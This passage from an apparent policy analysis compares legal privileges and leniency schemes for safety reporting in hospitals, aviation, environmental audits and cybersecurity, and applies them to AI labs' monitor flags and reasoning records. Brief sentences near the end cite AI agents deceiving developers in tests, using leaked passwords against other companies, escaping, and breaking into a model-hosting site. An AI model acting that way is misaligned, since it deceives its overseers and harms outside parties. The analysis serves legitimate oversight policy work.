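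That is lower than the 14% that OIG found in American hospitals, but higher than the 1% that Classen's team found in voluntary reports. The studies don't show that either country's law worked better, because they defined harm differently and the English one covered a single hospital in the first months of the national system. They do show that staff can file huge numbers of reports without a privilege, and that a reporting system can miss nearly all harm whether or not the reports are privileged.

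English doctors have less reason than American ones to fear a report. The NHS normally pays the compensation when its hospital staff are negligent, so a patient rarely sues the doctor personally. But the hospital can still lose a case because of what its staff wrote. If the hospital's liability were enough to stop staff from reporting, England should have far fewer reports than it does.

### Telling patients about errors at Michigan

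Starting in 2001, the University of Michigan's health system investigated possible errors and told patients, the people most likely to sue it, what it had found. It apologized and offered compensation if its care had been at fault, and defended itself in court if it thought the care had been reasonable.

In *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010), Kachalia and colleagues examined 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007 and compared the years before the program with those after it was fully in place.

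| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient visits, monthly rate | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient visits, monthly rate | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost per lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

The lawsuit rate fell by almost two-thirds. Kachalia and colleagues cautioned that they had no comparison group, and that malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during the later years. A later study of four Massachusetts hospitals with similar programs included comparison hospitals. Claims improved at some of the four, and the programs didn't make liability worse at any of them.

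These results count against the theory that honesty about mistakes is too expensive without secrecy. But they don't show what would happen without a privilege, because Michigan law continued to protect the hospital's internal peer reviews. The hospital told patients what had happened but kept its doctors' deliberations private. It also chose when to tell them, and could apologize and make an offer at the same time. A plaintiff who discovers an old warning in a company's files is likely to react differently from a patient told in this way.

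American hospitals are usually much less open. In OIG's 2018 sample, hospitals disclosed only about a third of the harm events to patients.

### What a proper test would need

No published study seems to isolate the effect of legal privilege on reporting. HHS OIG found research showing that individual patient safety organizations (PSOs) had helped their member hospitals, but little on whether the program had improved safety nationally. Studies of hospitals in a PSO also have a selection problem, because hospitals that care about safety are more likely to join one and would probably have reported more anyway.

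The secrecy makes a good study harder. When OIG counted the harm events that hospitals had voluntarily reported to outsiders, it had to leave out reports to PSOs, the ones the Act was supposed to encourage, because the Act protects them. A determined agency could solve this problem through the Act's exception for approved researchers.

Court decisions offer one way to isolate the privilege's effect. Kentucky's highest court narrowed the protection in 2014, and Florida's did something similar in 2017. Researchers could review patients' charts from before and after each ruling, in those states and neighboring ones, and calculate what share of the harm each hospital had recorded. If that share had moved in parallel in Florida and Georgia before the ruling, then fell only in Florida, the ruling would be a plausible cause. The researchers would also need to read the reports, because a hospital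 could keep filing the same number of them while its lawyers removed anything useful about the causes.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose the loss of a privilege reduced the capture rate from 45% to 35%. By a rough calculation, researchers would need about 3,000 harm events, 750 from each state in each period, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. To find that many at the rate of harm in OIG's second sample, they would have to read the charts of around 7,700 patients, ten times as many as OIG used. They would need still more because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes.

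A randomized experiment would be cheaper. The largest PSO in a 2023 survey worked with 946 hospitals. It could train staff at all of them in how to report, and clearly explain the privilege at a randomly chosen half. Researchers would then compare the share of harm that each group recorded and how candidly staff described it. This would measure the effect of knowing about the privilege, not of the law itself. But if even a clear explanation didn't change what nurses wrote, it would be hard to argue that the privilege encourages them to report.

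## Has the protection been used to hide harm?

Some hospitals and doctors have misused the legal protections for medical review, and others have kept quiet about colleagues they knew to be dangerous. But the worst documented cases have little to do with the 2005 Act. They involve older protections, or hospitals that said nothing.

Critics complain that a hospital can obey the law and still leave patients unaware of a danger, that it can label an ordinary record as protected, and that doctors can use a confidential review to get rid of a rival. Which law each complaint concerns matters because the laws protect different things. American Medical News (2005), citing a brief from two medical associations, reported that 49 states had some kind of peer-review protection.

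| Law | What it protects | What it asks in return |
|---|---|---|
| State peer-review laws | The records of review committees, to varying degrees | Varies by state |
| Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 | Hospitals and reviewers, from having to pay damages | A fair review in good faith, and federal reports on doctors the hospital disciplines |
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 | Reports and analysis prepared for a PSO | Keeping the material confidential |

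### A surgeon and his competitors

Timothy Patrick was a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, a city of about 10,000 people with one hospital. Most of the hospital's medical staff worked for a private group, the Astoria Clinic. In 1973 the clinic's partners invited Patrick to join them, but he opened a competing practice. Clinic doctors then sent him almost no patients, and referred some to surgeons as far as 50 miles away. They often refused to cover for him, yet criticized him for having inadequate backup.

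According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), one clinic partner then complained about Patrick's care of a patient. Another, who chaired the state committee that investigated Patrick, drafted the letter of reprimand. The state licensing board withdrew the letter after Patrick went to court. Two years later, at a third partner's request, the hospital reviewed whether Patrick should keep his right to practice there. The partner who had made the complaint chaired the hearing, and the panel's members refused to testify about whether they were biased. Patrick resigned before they reached a decision.

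A jury found that the clinic's doctors had set out to destroy a competitor and awarded Patrick $650,000, which antitrust law tripled. An appeals court called their conduct "shabby, unprincipled and unprofessional" but ruled that they were immune because, in its view, Oregon supervised peer review. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling because no state official had the power to overturn a hospital's decision about a doctor. The clinic's doctors had argued that the threat of antitrust suits would discourage people from taking part in peer review, but the Court said they should take that argument to Congress.

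Congress had already addressed this problem in the 1986 Act, which came too late to apply to Patrick's case. The Act protects reviewers from damages only if they reasonably believed they were improving care, made a reasonable effort to learn the facts, and gave the doctor notice and a hearing. LSU Law Center's *The Problem of Good Faith* concludes that these conditions would rule out immunity in a case like Patrick's.

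*Patrick* is good evidence that doctors can use a review against a rival, but it shows little about secrecy because the dispute was over immunity. Secrecy could still make such abuse harder to prove, because an accused doctor often needs to show that colleagues with worse records went unpunished. The surgeon Tara Loux wanted BayCare's files on other doctors for this reason.

Nobody knows how often this happens. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting* describes a 2025 survey of about 120 physicians, in which only 28% said they were always told when someone had filed a report about them. One wrote "Chair targets enemies," and another complained that the doctors who bill the most never get reported. The survey is small and relies on the doctors' own accounts, and a doctor might well call a deserved bad review a sham.

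### An anesthesiologist's references

The 1986 Act also created the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal file that hospitals must check before they let a new doctor practice. A hospital has to report a doctor to the Data Bank if it restricts the doctor's practice for more than 30 days over competence or conduct. Congress wanted to stop dangerous doctors from moving to a new hospital where nobody knew their history.

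In November 2000, managers at Lakeview Regional Medical Center in Louisiana found that Robert Berry, an anesthesiologist, was withdrawing excessive amounts of the narcotic Demerol without documenting it. The following March, staff found him groggy and unfit to work while on duty. The hospital's chief executive decided that Berry should no longer practice there. Berry's partners in a private medical group fired him, writing that his condition put patients "at significant risk."

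Nobody at Lakeview reported Berry to the state medical board or the Data Bank, and the chief executive locked the investigation files in his office. Sixty-eight days after the partners signed the termination letter, two of them wrote references calling Berry excellent. That October, Kadlec Medical Center in Washington State asked Lakeview whether Berry had faced discipline or shown signs of impairment. Lakeview was answering requests about 14 doctors at the time. It filled in the forms completely for 13, but for Berry it sent a short letter giving the dates he had been on staff.

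Kadlec let Berry practice. In November 2002, when he was again addicted to Demerol, a patient stopped breathing after what should have been a 15-minute operation. She never regained consciousness. Kadlec's insurer paid $7.5 million to settle with her family. The insurer and Kadlec then sued Lakeview and Berry's former partners. A jury awarded them $8.24 million but found Kadlec 17% at fault.

In *Kadlec Medical Center v. Lakeview Anesthesia Associates* (2008), the Fifth Circuit upheld the finding against the two doctors because their praise was plainly false. But it threw out the judgment against the hospital, holding that Lakeview's letter hadn't misled anyone and that Louisiana law didn't require the hospital to volunteer negative information. The judges could not find a case in any state that imposed such a duty on an employer that had merely stayed silent.

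The doctors were liable for writing something false, but the hospital wrote almost nothing and was not liable. A lawyer would probably advise another hospital to write as little as possible.

A privilege doesn't seem to have caused Lakeview's silence. The court thought the defendants were "rightly concerned" that Berry might sue them for defamation, and it also mentioned employees' privacy. A law that protected honest references would have directly addressed their fear of a defamation suit, but keeping the hospital's files out of malpractice suits would not.

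### Hospitals that never reported a doctor

Many other hospitals had reported nobody. Levine and Wolfe analyzed the Data Bank's figures in *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight*, a 2009 report for Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. By the end of 2007, 17 years after the Data Bank opened, 2,845 of 5,823 hospitals (49%) had never reported restricting a doctor's practice. In Louisiana, Lakeview's state, the share was about 70%. Hospitals filed an average of 650 such reports a year, though before the Data Bank opened the government had expected 5,000 a year and the American Medical Association 10,000.

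The American Hospital Association replied that the number of reports doesn't show whether patients are in danger, according to Good Morning America. The objection has some force, since a rural hospital with ten doctors may go decades without needing to discipline one. Hospitals had filed 11,221 reports, or about two each. If those reports had been spread across hospitals at random, about 15% of hospitals would have had none. Differences in size would raise that share, though it's hard to say whether they would raise it to the actual 49%.

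The evidence on how hospitals avoid the reporting rule is harder to dismiss. Levine and Wolfe cite a federally funded study which found that hospitals kept suspensions under 31 days so they wouldn't have to report them. A medical board official told Public Citizen that some hospitals had doctors take a "leave of absence" instead.

The Pulitzer Center's *She Felt ‘Like a Human Septic Tank.’* (2023), an investigation by the news site Gothamist, follows a gynecologist who moved to other states after New York revoked his license in 1991. In 2004 an Oklahoma hospital suspended him, investigated, and lifted the restrictions. Its administrator wrote to him that "there is no reportable event" because the matter had taken less than 30 days.

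At the gynecologist's next Oklahoma hospital, the medical director kept a private file on him in a desk drawer, listing at least eight patients whose cases seemed abnormal. The director later testified that he had seen no surgical errors but had warned the gynecologist about bladder injuries. About a month after the warning, another patient was badly injured in the same type of operation. The director then wrote to the gynecologist that he would do no more of these operations, "the privilege of which you have voluntarily denied yourself." Because the restriction was voluntary, the hospital didn't have to report it. The patient sued and settled, but her lawyer never saw what was in the file.

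AI labs would face similar temptations under a law that required them to report only certain incidents. If the duty depended on how long an agent was out of control, or on whether the lab had opened a formal investigation, a lab could avoid reporting by ending the episode just before the time limit or by calling the investigation something else.

The newest national figure is only slightly better. Gothamist reported in 2023 that about 45% of hospitals had never reported a doctor in 33 years. Even that small improvement is weak evidence that hospitals are reporting more often, because a single report permanently removes a hospital from the "never reported" group.

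Reports can be missing because a hospital is disorganized, even if no one is hiding harm. GAO's *Veterans Health Care* (2026) examined 104 doctors and other providers whose care had raised concerns at five government hospitals for veterans. For seven of them, the hospitals never started the process of deciding whether to report them to state boards or the Data Bank. Staff blamed limited training, among other things. All five hospitals also had missing or incomplete records of their reviews. The five hospitals aren't a representative sample.

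The worst case in Levine and Wolfe's report involved no secret review. Between 1992 and 2002, two physicians at Redding Medical Center in California performed unnecessary heart surgery on hundreds of patients. Although federal law would have protected honest reviewers from damages, the hospital didn't review the program, because one of the physicians was prestigious and the operations brought in a lot of money.

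### What happens to hospitals that don't report

A hospital that substantially fails to report can lose its immunity under the 1986 Act for three years. Making protection depend on warning others is sensible in principle, but by November 2008 the government had never taken immunity away from any hospital. Levine and Wolfe wanted Congress to add fines.

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that runs the Data Bank, told Gothamist that it typically responds when a hospital or a whistleblower alerts it to a problem. It can then investigate, make the hospital submit the missing report, and publish the hospital's name. But few people outside a hospital know when it has disciplined a doctor, so few can alert HRSA to a missing report.

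Reporting doesn't guarantee a response either. Almost 1,000 physicians had at least two hospital reports against them in the Data Bank, and one had nine, but none had later discipline from a state licensing board.

The 2005 Act lacks even this kind of bargain. It sets no fine for calling an ordinary record protected, and if nobody challenges the claim, the record stays secret.

### Ordinary records with a protected label

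The best way to find out whether a hospital has mislabeled a record is for a judge to read it. In the *BayCare* dispute, the judge eventually read the files and found them privileged. In Kentucky, *Tibbs* also called for a private inspection, but its purpose was to separate state-required facts from protected analysis, not to check whether the hospital had misrepresented its records.

In most of the claims that hospitals lost, the dispute was over what the law meant. In *Venosh v. Henzes*, a 2013 case about a knee replacement that damaged an artery and nerves, a Pennsylvania trial court refused to protect two event reports that nurses had written. It held that the 2005 Act covers only material that a hospital has sent to a PSO. Faben and colleagues, who defend hospitals, say the court ignored the Act's separate protection for internal deliberations. If they are right, the hospital was correct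 to label the reports as protected.

State peer-review claims have failed for similar reasons. After an inmate died in Maricopa County, Arizona, the group responsible for jail healthcare wrote a "critical incident report," as its own policies and national standards required. The family sued in federal court, and judges ordered the county to hand over the report, according to American Medical News. The medical associations complained that federal courts wouldn't recognize a privilege for honest peer review. The dispute was about whether the privilege existed in federal court, so the county's loss doesn't prove it acted in bad faith.

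HHS's 2016 guidance describes hospitals hiding legally required records in the protected system. This is stronger evidence of abuse, but it doesn't show how common the practice was.

### Florida opens the files

In November 2004, more than 80% of Florida voters approved Amendment 7, which is close to the opposite of a privilege for safety reports. It gave patients a constitutional right to see "any records" that a hospital or doctor made or received in the course of business about an adverse medical incident. The right covers incidents that harmed other patients and incidents that could have caused an injury but didn't.

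Hospitals first fought Amendment 7 with Florida's existing peer-review laws, but the state's highest court ruled in two cases that the amendment had eliminated those laws' protection from discovery, as Foley & Lardner's *Peer Review Protections After Amendment 7* (2008) explains. A trial court held in 2011 that the records still couldn't be admitted as evidence, according to the law firm Carlton Fields. Under that ruling, a patient's lawyer could read about earlier accidents and look for other proof of them, but couldn't show the reports to a jury.

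One hospital withheld reviews by outside experts, which it had sometimes requested when a lawsuit seemed imminent. An appeals court agreed that these weren't part of the hospital's routine peer review, so the amendment didn't cover them. The state's highest court overturned that decision in *Edwards v. Thomas* (2017). If the appeals court's decision had stood, a hospital could have avoided the amendment by sending its most worrying cases to outside reviewers.

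The 2005 Act gave hospitals a better argument, because federal law generally overrides state law, including state constitutions. Marie Charles suffered a severe neurological injury at Southern Baptist Hospital in Jacksonville, and her family blamed negligence. They asked for the hospital's records of adverse incidents from the three years before her treatment.

The hospital handed over the reports it had filed with the state, along with two internal "occurrence reports" about Charles herself. It refused to produce other occurrence reports, arguing that they were in its system for reporting to a PSO. So the family could learn what the hospital had recorded about her case, but not whether similar things had happened to other patients. A plaintiff needs information about those earlier incidents to prove that a hospital ignored a warning. In a suit against an AI lab, the equivalent would be earlier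 flags about the same behavior in runs for other customers.

The trial judge ordered the hospital to produce the reports. An appeals court reversed the order in 2015, holding that the Act protects a document if the hospital puts it in the system for a PSO and keeps no copy elsewhere. The family and the hospital then settled. The day before the state's highest court was to hear the case, they asked to end it. The court refused because the appeals court's ruling would have bound trial judges throughout Florida.

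In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc.* (2017), a majority of the Florida Supreme Court held that the Act doesn't protect incident reports that state law already requires. It warned that hospitals could otherwise make "strategic use" of the Act by putting every report in the protected system. The court didn't find that Southern Baptist had created its system to hide anything, so the case is better evidence of what a broad privilege would permit than of actual bad faith. WUSF (2017) reported that two dissenters thought the court shouldn't have ruled after the settlement.

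Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida (2017) asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that a state can't change Congress's definition of a protected record. The Court declined in October 2017, according to Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected*.

The dispute came back five years later in *Tallahassee Memorial v. Wiles*. Jade Wiles had gone to the hospital at 39 weeks pregnant after noticing her baby moving less, and she later sued it. The Florida First District Court of Appeal, whose ruling in *Charles* had been overturned, held that the hospital's safety event report was privileged and that federal law overrode Amendment 7. It asked the state's highest court to settle the question. But this case ended in a settlement too, according to *Wiles v. Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc* (2023), a summary from the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' association,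 and Florida's hospitals and patients still don't have a clear answer.

### Did Florida's hospitals report less?

If fear of lawsuits keeps people from reporting, Amendment 7 should have reduced reporting in Florida. ATrain Education's *Florida*, a training course for physical therapists, cites a 2005 article by Barach in which risk managers said the amendment had immediately reduced adverse event reports across the state.

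This is weak evidence. The managers worked for the institutions that the amendment had exposed, and the course gives no counts. They also spoke within about a year of the vote, before the courts had decided what hospitals had to disclose. On the same day, voters had also approved Amendment 8, which took licenses away from doctors with three malpractice findings against them. According to the course, Amendment 8 discouraged reporting too, so either amendment could have caused a decline.

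Florida does count some of the most serious cases. It recorded 859 adverse incidents in 2021, including 184 deaths, according to Elite Learning's *Florida Physician 26-Hour Ebook Continuing Education*. We would need comparable figures from before 2004 to tell whether reporting fell. The total also covers only events that hospitals must report to the state. Any chilling effect would probably be larger on voluntary reports of near misses, which the amendment also let patients see.

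The American Medical Association warned that such disclosure could stifle the sharing of safety information (Parks, *Confidential patient safety information threatened in Florida court case*). That remains plausible, and one patient safety organization later said that some Florida hospitals were withholding information from it. But although Florida's law changed more dramatically than any other state's, nobody seems to have published a count that would show how the change affected reporting.

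### What patients can still prove

Supporters of the 2005 Act answer that it keeps analysis confidential but not the facts. When Congress passed it, Senator Ted Kennedy said that patients would keep access to original records such as their charts. The hospital in *Charles* produced its reports on Charles herself. A patient who sues can also question the people who were there.

The reply works best when the chart is complete, and the family in *Daley* disputed that it was. It also doesn't help patients who have never sued. A person choosing a surgeon can't question the nurses, and the public can't look up a named doctor in the Data Bank.

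Defenders can also point out that patients still win money. The families in the Kadlec and Charles cases settled, as did Wiles. Decisions for the plaintiff are rarer. The Center for Justice & Democracy, which opposes limits on lawsuits, cites a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 doctors in which only 1 in 50 said that a malpractice suit had ended in one. Because many suits are weak and many strong ones settle, the survey doesn't show that privileges defeat good claims. We also can't tell from the successful cases how many other patients gave up because they couldn't get the evidence.

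Settlements also make abuse harder to measure. Both of the main Florida disputes between hospitals and patients ended in settlements, which left the legal question in *Wiles* open. A hospital with a doubtful claim of privilege can pay the patient before a judge reads the file. The records that judges rule on are therefore a poor sample of all the records that hospitals withhold.

A fair estimate would require someone to read a random sample of protected files, including those whose protection nobody has challenged, and decide how many deserved it. Levine and Wolfe wanted HRSA to seek legal authority to demand hospitals' peer-review records, so it could check whether hospitals were reporting the doctors they disciplined. An inspector with that power could also have seen the files that Lakeview's chief executive locked in his office.

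## What has worked elsewhere besides secrecy?

Pilots, factory managers and network engineers find problems that could get them or their employers punished. US law encourages them to report these problems mostly by reducing the punishment, and it often lets plaintiffs obtain the records. Aviation is the best test of whether reduced punishment is enough, because courts ordered airlines to hand over voluntary safety reports after crashes, and employees kept filing them.

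### How a NASA form protects a pilot

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a controller's clearance, descended too early on the way into Dulles Airport and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

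The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can punish the pilots it regulates, so it asked NASA, which had no role in enforcement, to collect reports of near misses. The resulting program, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, opened in April 1976.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes sending NASA a report after flying through a corner of restricted airspace. Another radio call had blocked part of a controller's instruction, so Accascina heard permission to enter when the controller had said to stay out.

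Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then returns the top strip of the form, with the pilot's name and the date stamp, as proof of filing. Staff delete their own copy of those details, remove anything else that could identify the pilot, and destroy the original report. Anyone, including a plaintiff's lawyer, can search the public database, but NASA no longer has a record of who wrote each report.

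The strip is useful if the FAA later brings a case. The agency may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident, and no sign that the pilot was unqualified;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years; and
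- the pilot sent the report within ten days.

The FAA also promises not to use the reports themselves as evidence in enforcement, so the scheme protects individual workers from the regulator. This protection again excludes accidents and crimes, whereas the hospital privilege covers the analysis of a patient's death as fully as that of a near miss.

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023 and says it now usually gets more than 10,000 a month, though it got 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air-taxi pilots filed just over half of those. NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, but it sends alerts to those who can. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" on closed pavement and move it closer to the runway, so crews wouldn't mistake the area for a taxiway.

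The count shows that a worker-protection scheme can attract a steady flow of reports for 50 years without giving airlines a privilege over their own files. As with hospital reports, it doesn't measure what share of incidents pilots report.

### Airlines' safety reports in crash lawsuits

Airlines also run their own reporting schemes under the FAA's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). An employee reports an incident to a committee that typically includes the airline, the union and the FAA. If the report is the only evidence of a violation, the FAA takes no action. If other evidence exists, the FAA can issue at most a warning or a letter of correction. The airline can require corrective action such as retraining, but it can't use the report to discipline the employee.

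None of this stops a plaintiff from asking for the report after a crash. The first important ruling favored the airlines. In lawsuits over a 1995 crash in Colombia, American Airlines refused to produce 23 documents from an early version of the program. In *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995* (1997), a federal court in Florida rejected the self-critical analysis privilege but created a new, qualified one. Plaintiffs could get the reports only if they showed a specific need for them and proved they couldn't find the information elsewhere.

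Other federal courts didn't follow. In 2006 a Comair jet crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, killing 49 people, and the families asked for the airline's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) reports. The FAA, Southwest Airlines and a pilots' union filed briefs supporting Comair, according to Insurance Journal's *Aviation Officials Say Kentucky Ruling Could Jeopardize Safety Reporting* (2008). Comair warned that without a privilege the program would "wither and die." The court told Comair to take that argument to the FAA or Congress and ordered disclosure under a confidentiality order, according to Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008).

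Congress responded in 2012 only by barring the FAA from releasing these reports to the public. This confidentiality doesn't cover the airline's own copies. In *Neill v. Colgan Air, Inc. et al* (2013), which arose from a crash near Buffalo that killed 50 people, a federal court in New York ordered another airline to produce its ASAP reports going back to 2005. The judge pointed out that Congress had created a privilege for cockpit voice recorders, so it evidently knew how to create one when it wanted to.

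According to AIN's *FAA Sees Trust Growing with Compliance Program* (2019), employees filed 131,000 ASAP reports in a recent 12-month period, 26% more than in 2016. This is some of the strongest evidence against the claim that people stop reporting when plaintiffs can read what they wrote. It isn't conclusive, since more flights or more participating airlines could hide a decline in each employee's willingness to report. The reports may also have become blander, which a count wouldn't show. And crashes are so rare that a pilot can reasonably expect that no plaintiff will ever read a given report, whereas a lab that deploys millions of agents might expect lawsuits more often.

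A dispute about punishment did drive airlines out of the program, at least for a time. American and Delta left in 2008 after union leaders complained that the airlines had unfairly punished pilots who reported problems, according to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*. The Lexington ruling came out the same year and may have made things worse, but the union leaders were complaining about employers, not plaintiffs.

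Leniency can also be abused. In January 2006 a contract mechanic in El Paso was killed while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within 24 hours the pilots submitted the accident to their airline's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which accepted it. An FAA inspector's complaint led to an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG, 2009). The auditors told the FAA to clarify which events the program excluded and to remind employees that it wasn't an amnesty.

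### Environmental audits: a privilege or a discount

An environmental audit is a company's own check on whether it is breaking pollution rules. Oregon passed the first privilege for these audits in 1993, and more than 20 states soon had a privilege, some form of immunity, or both.

A typical privilege kept the audit report from state regulators as well as plaintiffs. But a company lost the protection if it found a violation and didn't promptly start to fix it, a condition the hospital law lacks. The privilege also didn't cover measurements that other laws required the company to make.

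The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed these laws. It warned some states that they could lose the authority to run federal pollution programs, and several, including Texas, narrowed their statutes. The EPA instead offered lower fines under a policy it adopted in 1995 and revised in 2000.

The policy divides a fine into the money the company saved by breaking the rule and an amount for the seriousness of the violation. Suppose a factory saved $30,000 by not installing a filter and would normally pay another $100,000 for seriousness. If it meets all the conditions, the EPA waives the $100,000 but can still collect the $30,000. If it meets the other conditions but found the problem by chance instead of through an audit or a similar system, the EPA waives only 75% of the $100,000, so the factory could owe $55,000 in total.

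To qualify under the EPA's audit policy, a company must tell the agency within 21 days of discovering a violation, and before the government or a plaintiff would have found it anyway. It must normally fix the problem within 60 days and take steps to prevent another. Repeat violations, violations that caused serious harm, and violations found through legally required monitoring don't qualify. The policy protects the company from the regulator, but private plaintiffs can still sue over the violation it admitted.

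Two surveys bear on whether either approach worked, though both rely on what companies said about themselves. When the EPA announced its policy, it cited a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse. In that survey, the few large and midsize companies that didn't audit mostly saw no need to, and they ranked worries about confidentiality among their least important reasons. A 1998 survey for the National Conference of State Legislatures found no sign that the state laws had led factories to audit more.

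Pollution data are more favorable to the state laws. Guerrero and Innes compared facilities in states with different laws up to 2003 and linked privilege and limited immunity to lower pollution. But the federal discount was available in every state from 1996, so much of their comparison measures the effect of adding a privilege to a discount and can't show how a privilege alone would compare with a discount alone.

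*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) examined who used the discount by matching disclosures to the EPA with facilities' enforcement histories. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them, or if they had immunity for what they disclosed. Leniency seems to work best when companies think they may get caught. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), by the same researchers, found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance, and that regulators inspected them less. But companies chose whether to disclose, so better-managed ones may have improved for other reasons.

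*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations companies disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found on its own, and concluded that companies mostly reported minor ones, such as missing paperwork. A similar discount for AI labs could lead them to report thousands of low-severity flags and very few serious ones.

### The 2015 cybersecurity law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets a company monitor its own computer systems "for cybersecurity purposes." Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability*, courts must dismiss any suit over that monitoring. This addresses the concern that reading network traffic might itself violate a privacy or wiretapping law. The Act doesn't require courts to dismiss a suit claiming that the company saw an attack in its logs and carelessly did nothing.

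The law also protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators," such as the address of a malicious website, with one another or with the government. To qualify, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. Nobody can then sue it for sharing, and antitrust law doesn't apply to the exchange. Journalists can't obtain the material under freedom of information laws, and regulators generally can't use it to punish the company's lawful activities. The law doesn't require companies to share indicators or to act on warnings they receive.

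Sharing information under the act also doesn't waive any legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. Without such a clause, a lab that shows a privileged document to a regulator risks losing the privilege. But the clause only preserves existing privilege, so sharing an ordinary monitoring log doesn't make it privileged.

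The Act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since revived it through a series of short extensions. The latest lasts until December 11, 2026, and industry groups want a renewal through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long-term renewal because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech.

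The lapse was a small natural experiment. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term law, but that the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protection, and one bill would have applied it retroactively to the lapse.

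Legal protection wasn't enough to keep companies in the government's sharing system. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024, although the law hadn't changed. The auditors blamed the drop on poor recruitment. The number of indicators rose tenfold between 2023 and 2024, to over 10 million, but one company supplied most of them. Companies can also share through private groups, so these figures understate total sharing.

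In 2022 Congress added a separate law that requires certain companies to report cyberattacks and ransom payments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the government had decided it needed mandatory reports to get a fuller picture. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes this as part of a broader move in cybersecurity away from relying on voluntary standards.

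A lab could already use the 2015 Act for some flags. If a monitor catches an agent using a leaked password against another company, the lab could probably share the technical details with that company as a threat indicator. A flag about an agent that deceived its developer during a test would be much harder to fit under the Act, which doesn't specifically mention AI. Sharing most indicators also causes a company little embarrassment because they describe an outside attacker, whereas a lab's most important flags describe its own product as the attacker.

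### Which of these resembles a lab?

| Scheme | Who gets protection | From what | Main conditions | Can a plaintiff get the company's own record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA reports | Worker | FAA fines and suspensions | Inadvertent, no accident or crime, filed within 10 days | Yes |
| ASAP | Mainly worker | FAA penalties and discipline by the airline | Committee accepts the report | Usually |
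| State audit privilege | Company | Use of the audit report as evidence | Prompt repair | Usually not in state court |
| EPA discount | Company | Part of the fine | Prompt disclosure and repair, no serious harm | Yes |
| 2015 cybersecurity law | Company | Suits over monitoring and sharing | Cybersecurity purpose, personal data removed | Yes, unless another privilege applies |

A lab's monitor raises flags automatically, so leniency toward workers would matter mainly when an engineer has to write down why a flag was dismissed and might be blamed. Removing names would protect the engineer much better than the lab, because only a few companies build the most advanced models. For example, a description of an agent breaking into a site that hosts AI models would have identified OpenAI immediately.

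Aviation's Flight Operational Quality Assurance programs are a closer match. They use software to search data from ordinary flights for events such as an approach that was too fast. Airlines join voluntarily, and the FAA promises not to use data from programs it has approved to punish the airline or its crews, except for crimes and deliberate acts. The same section of the U.S. Code that keeps the FAA from publishing ASAP reports covers this data, but in either case it does not protect the airline's own copy from plaintiffs.

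The cockpit voice recorder is even more like a chain of thought, since it captures what pilots say to each other as they work. Airliners must carry one, so an airline can't avoid bad evidence by not installing it. Congress still gave these recordings its strongest protection. After a crash, federal investigators publish only the relevant parts of the transcript. If a plaintiff wants more, a judge reviews the recording privately and decides whether a fair trial requires its release.

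The EPA's discount is the closest match to a lab's situation, because a company must choose whether to look for its own violations and then whether to admit them. But its success depends on inspectors, and labs have far less reason to fear them. Justin Philip Flores, commenting on Accascina's article, observed that air traffic controllers can see a plane stray without waiting for a report, while the public learns of an AI model's escape only when a company chooses to disclose it. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself, so his claim is slightly too strong, but it holds for anything that happens inside a lab.

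The fines are small too. In the earlier hypothetical, monitoring without a privilege added $1.5 million to a lab's expected liability. California's AI law allows a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. If the state would otherwise discover one concealed violation in ten, a promise to waive that fine would be worth about $100,000 to the lab.

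## What could a protection for model-reasoning records look like?

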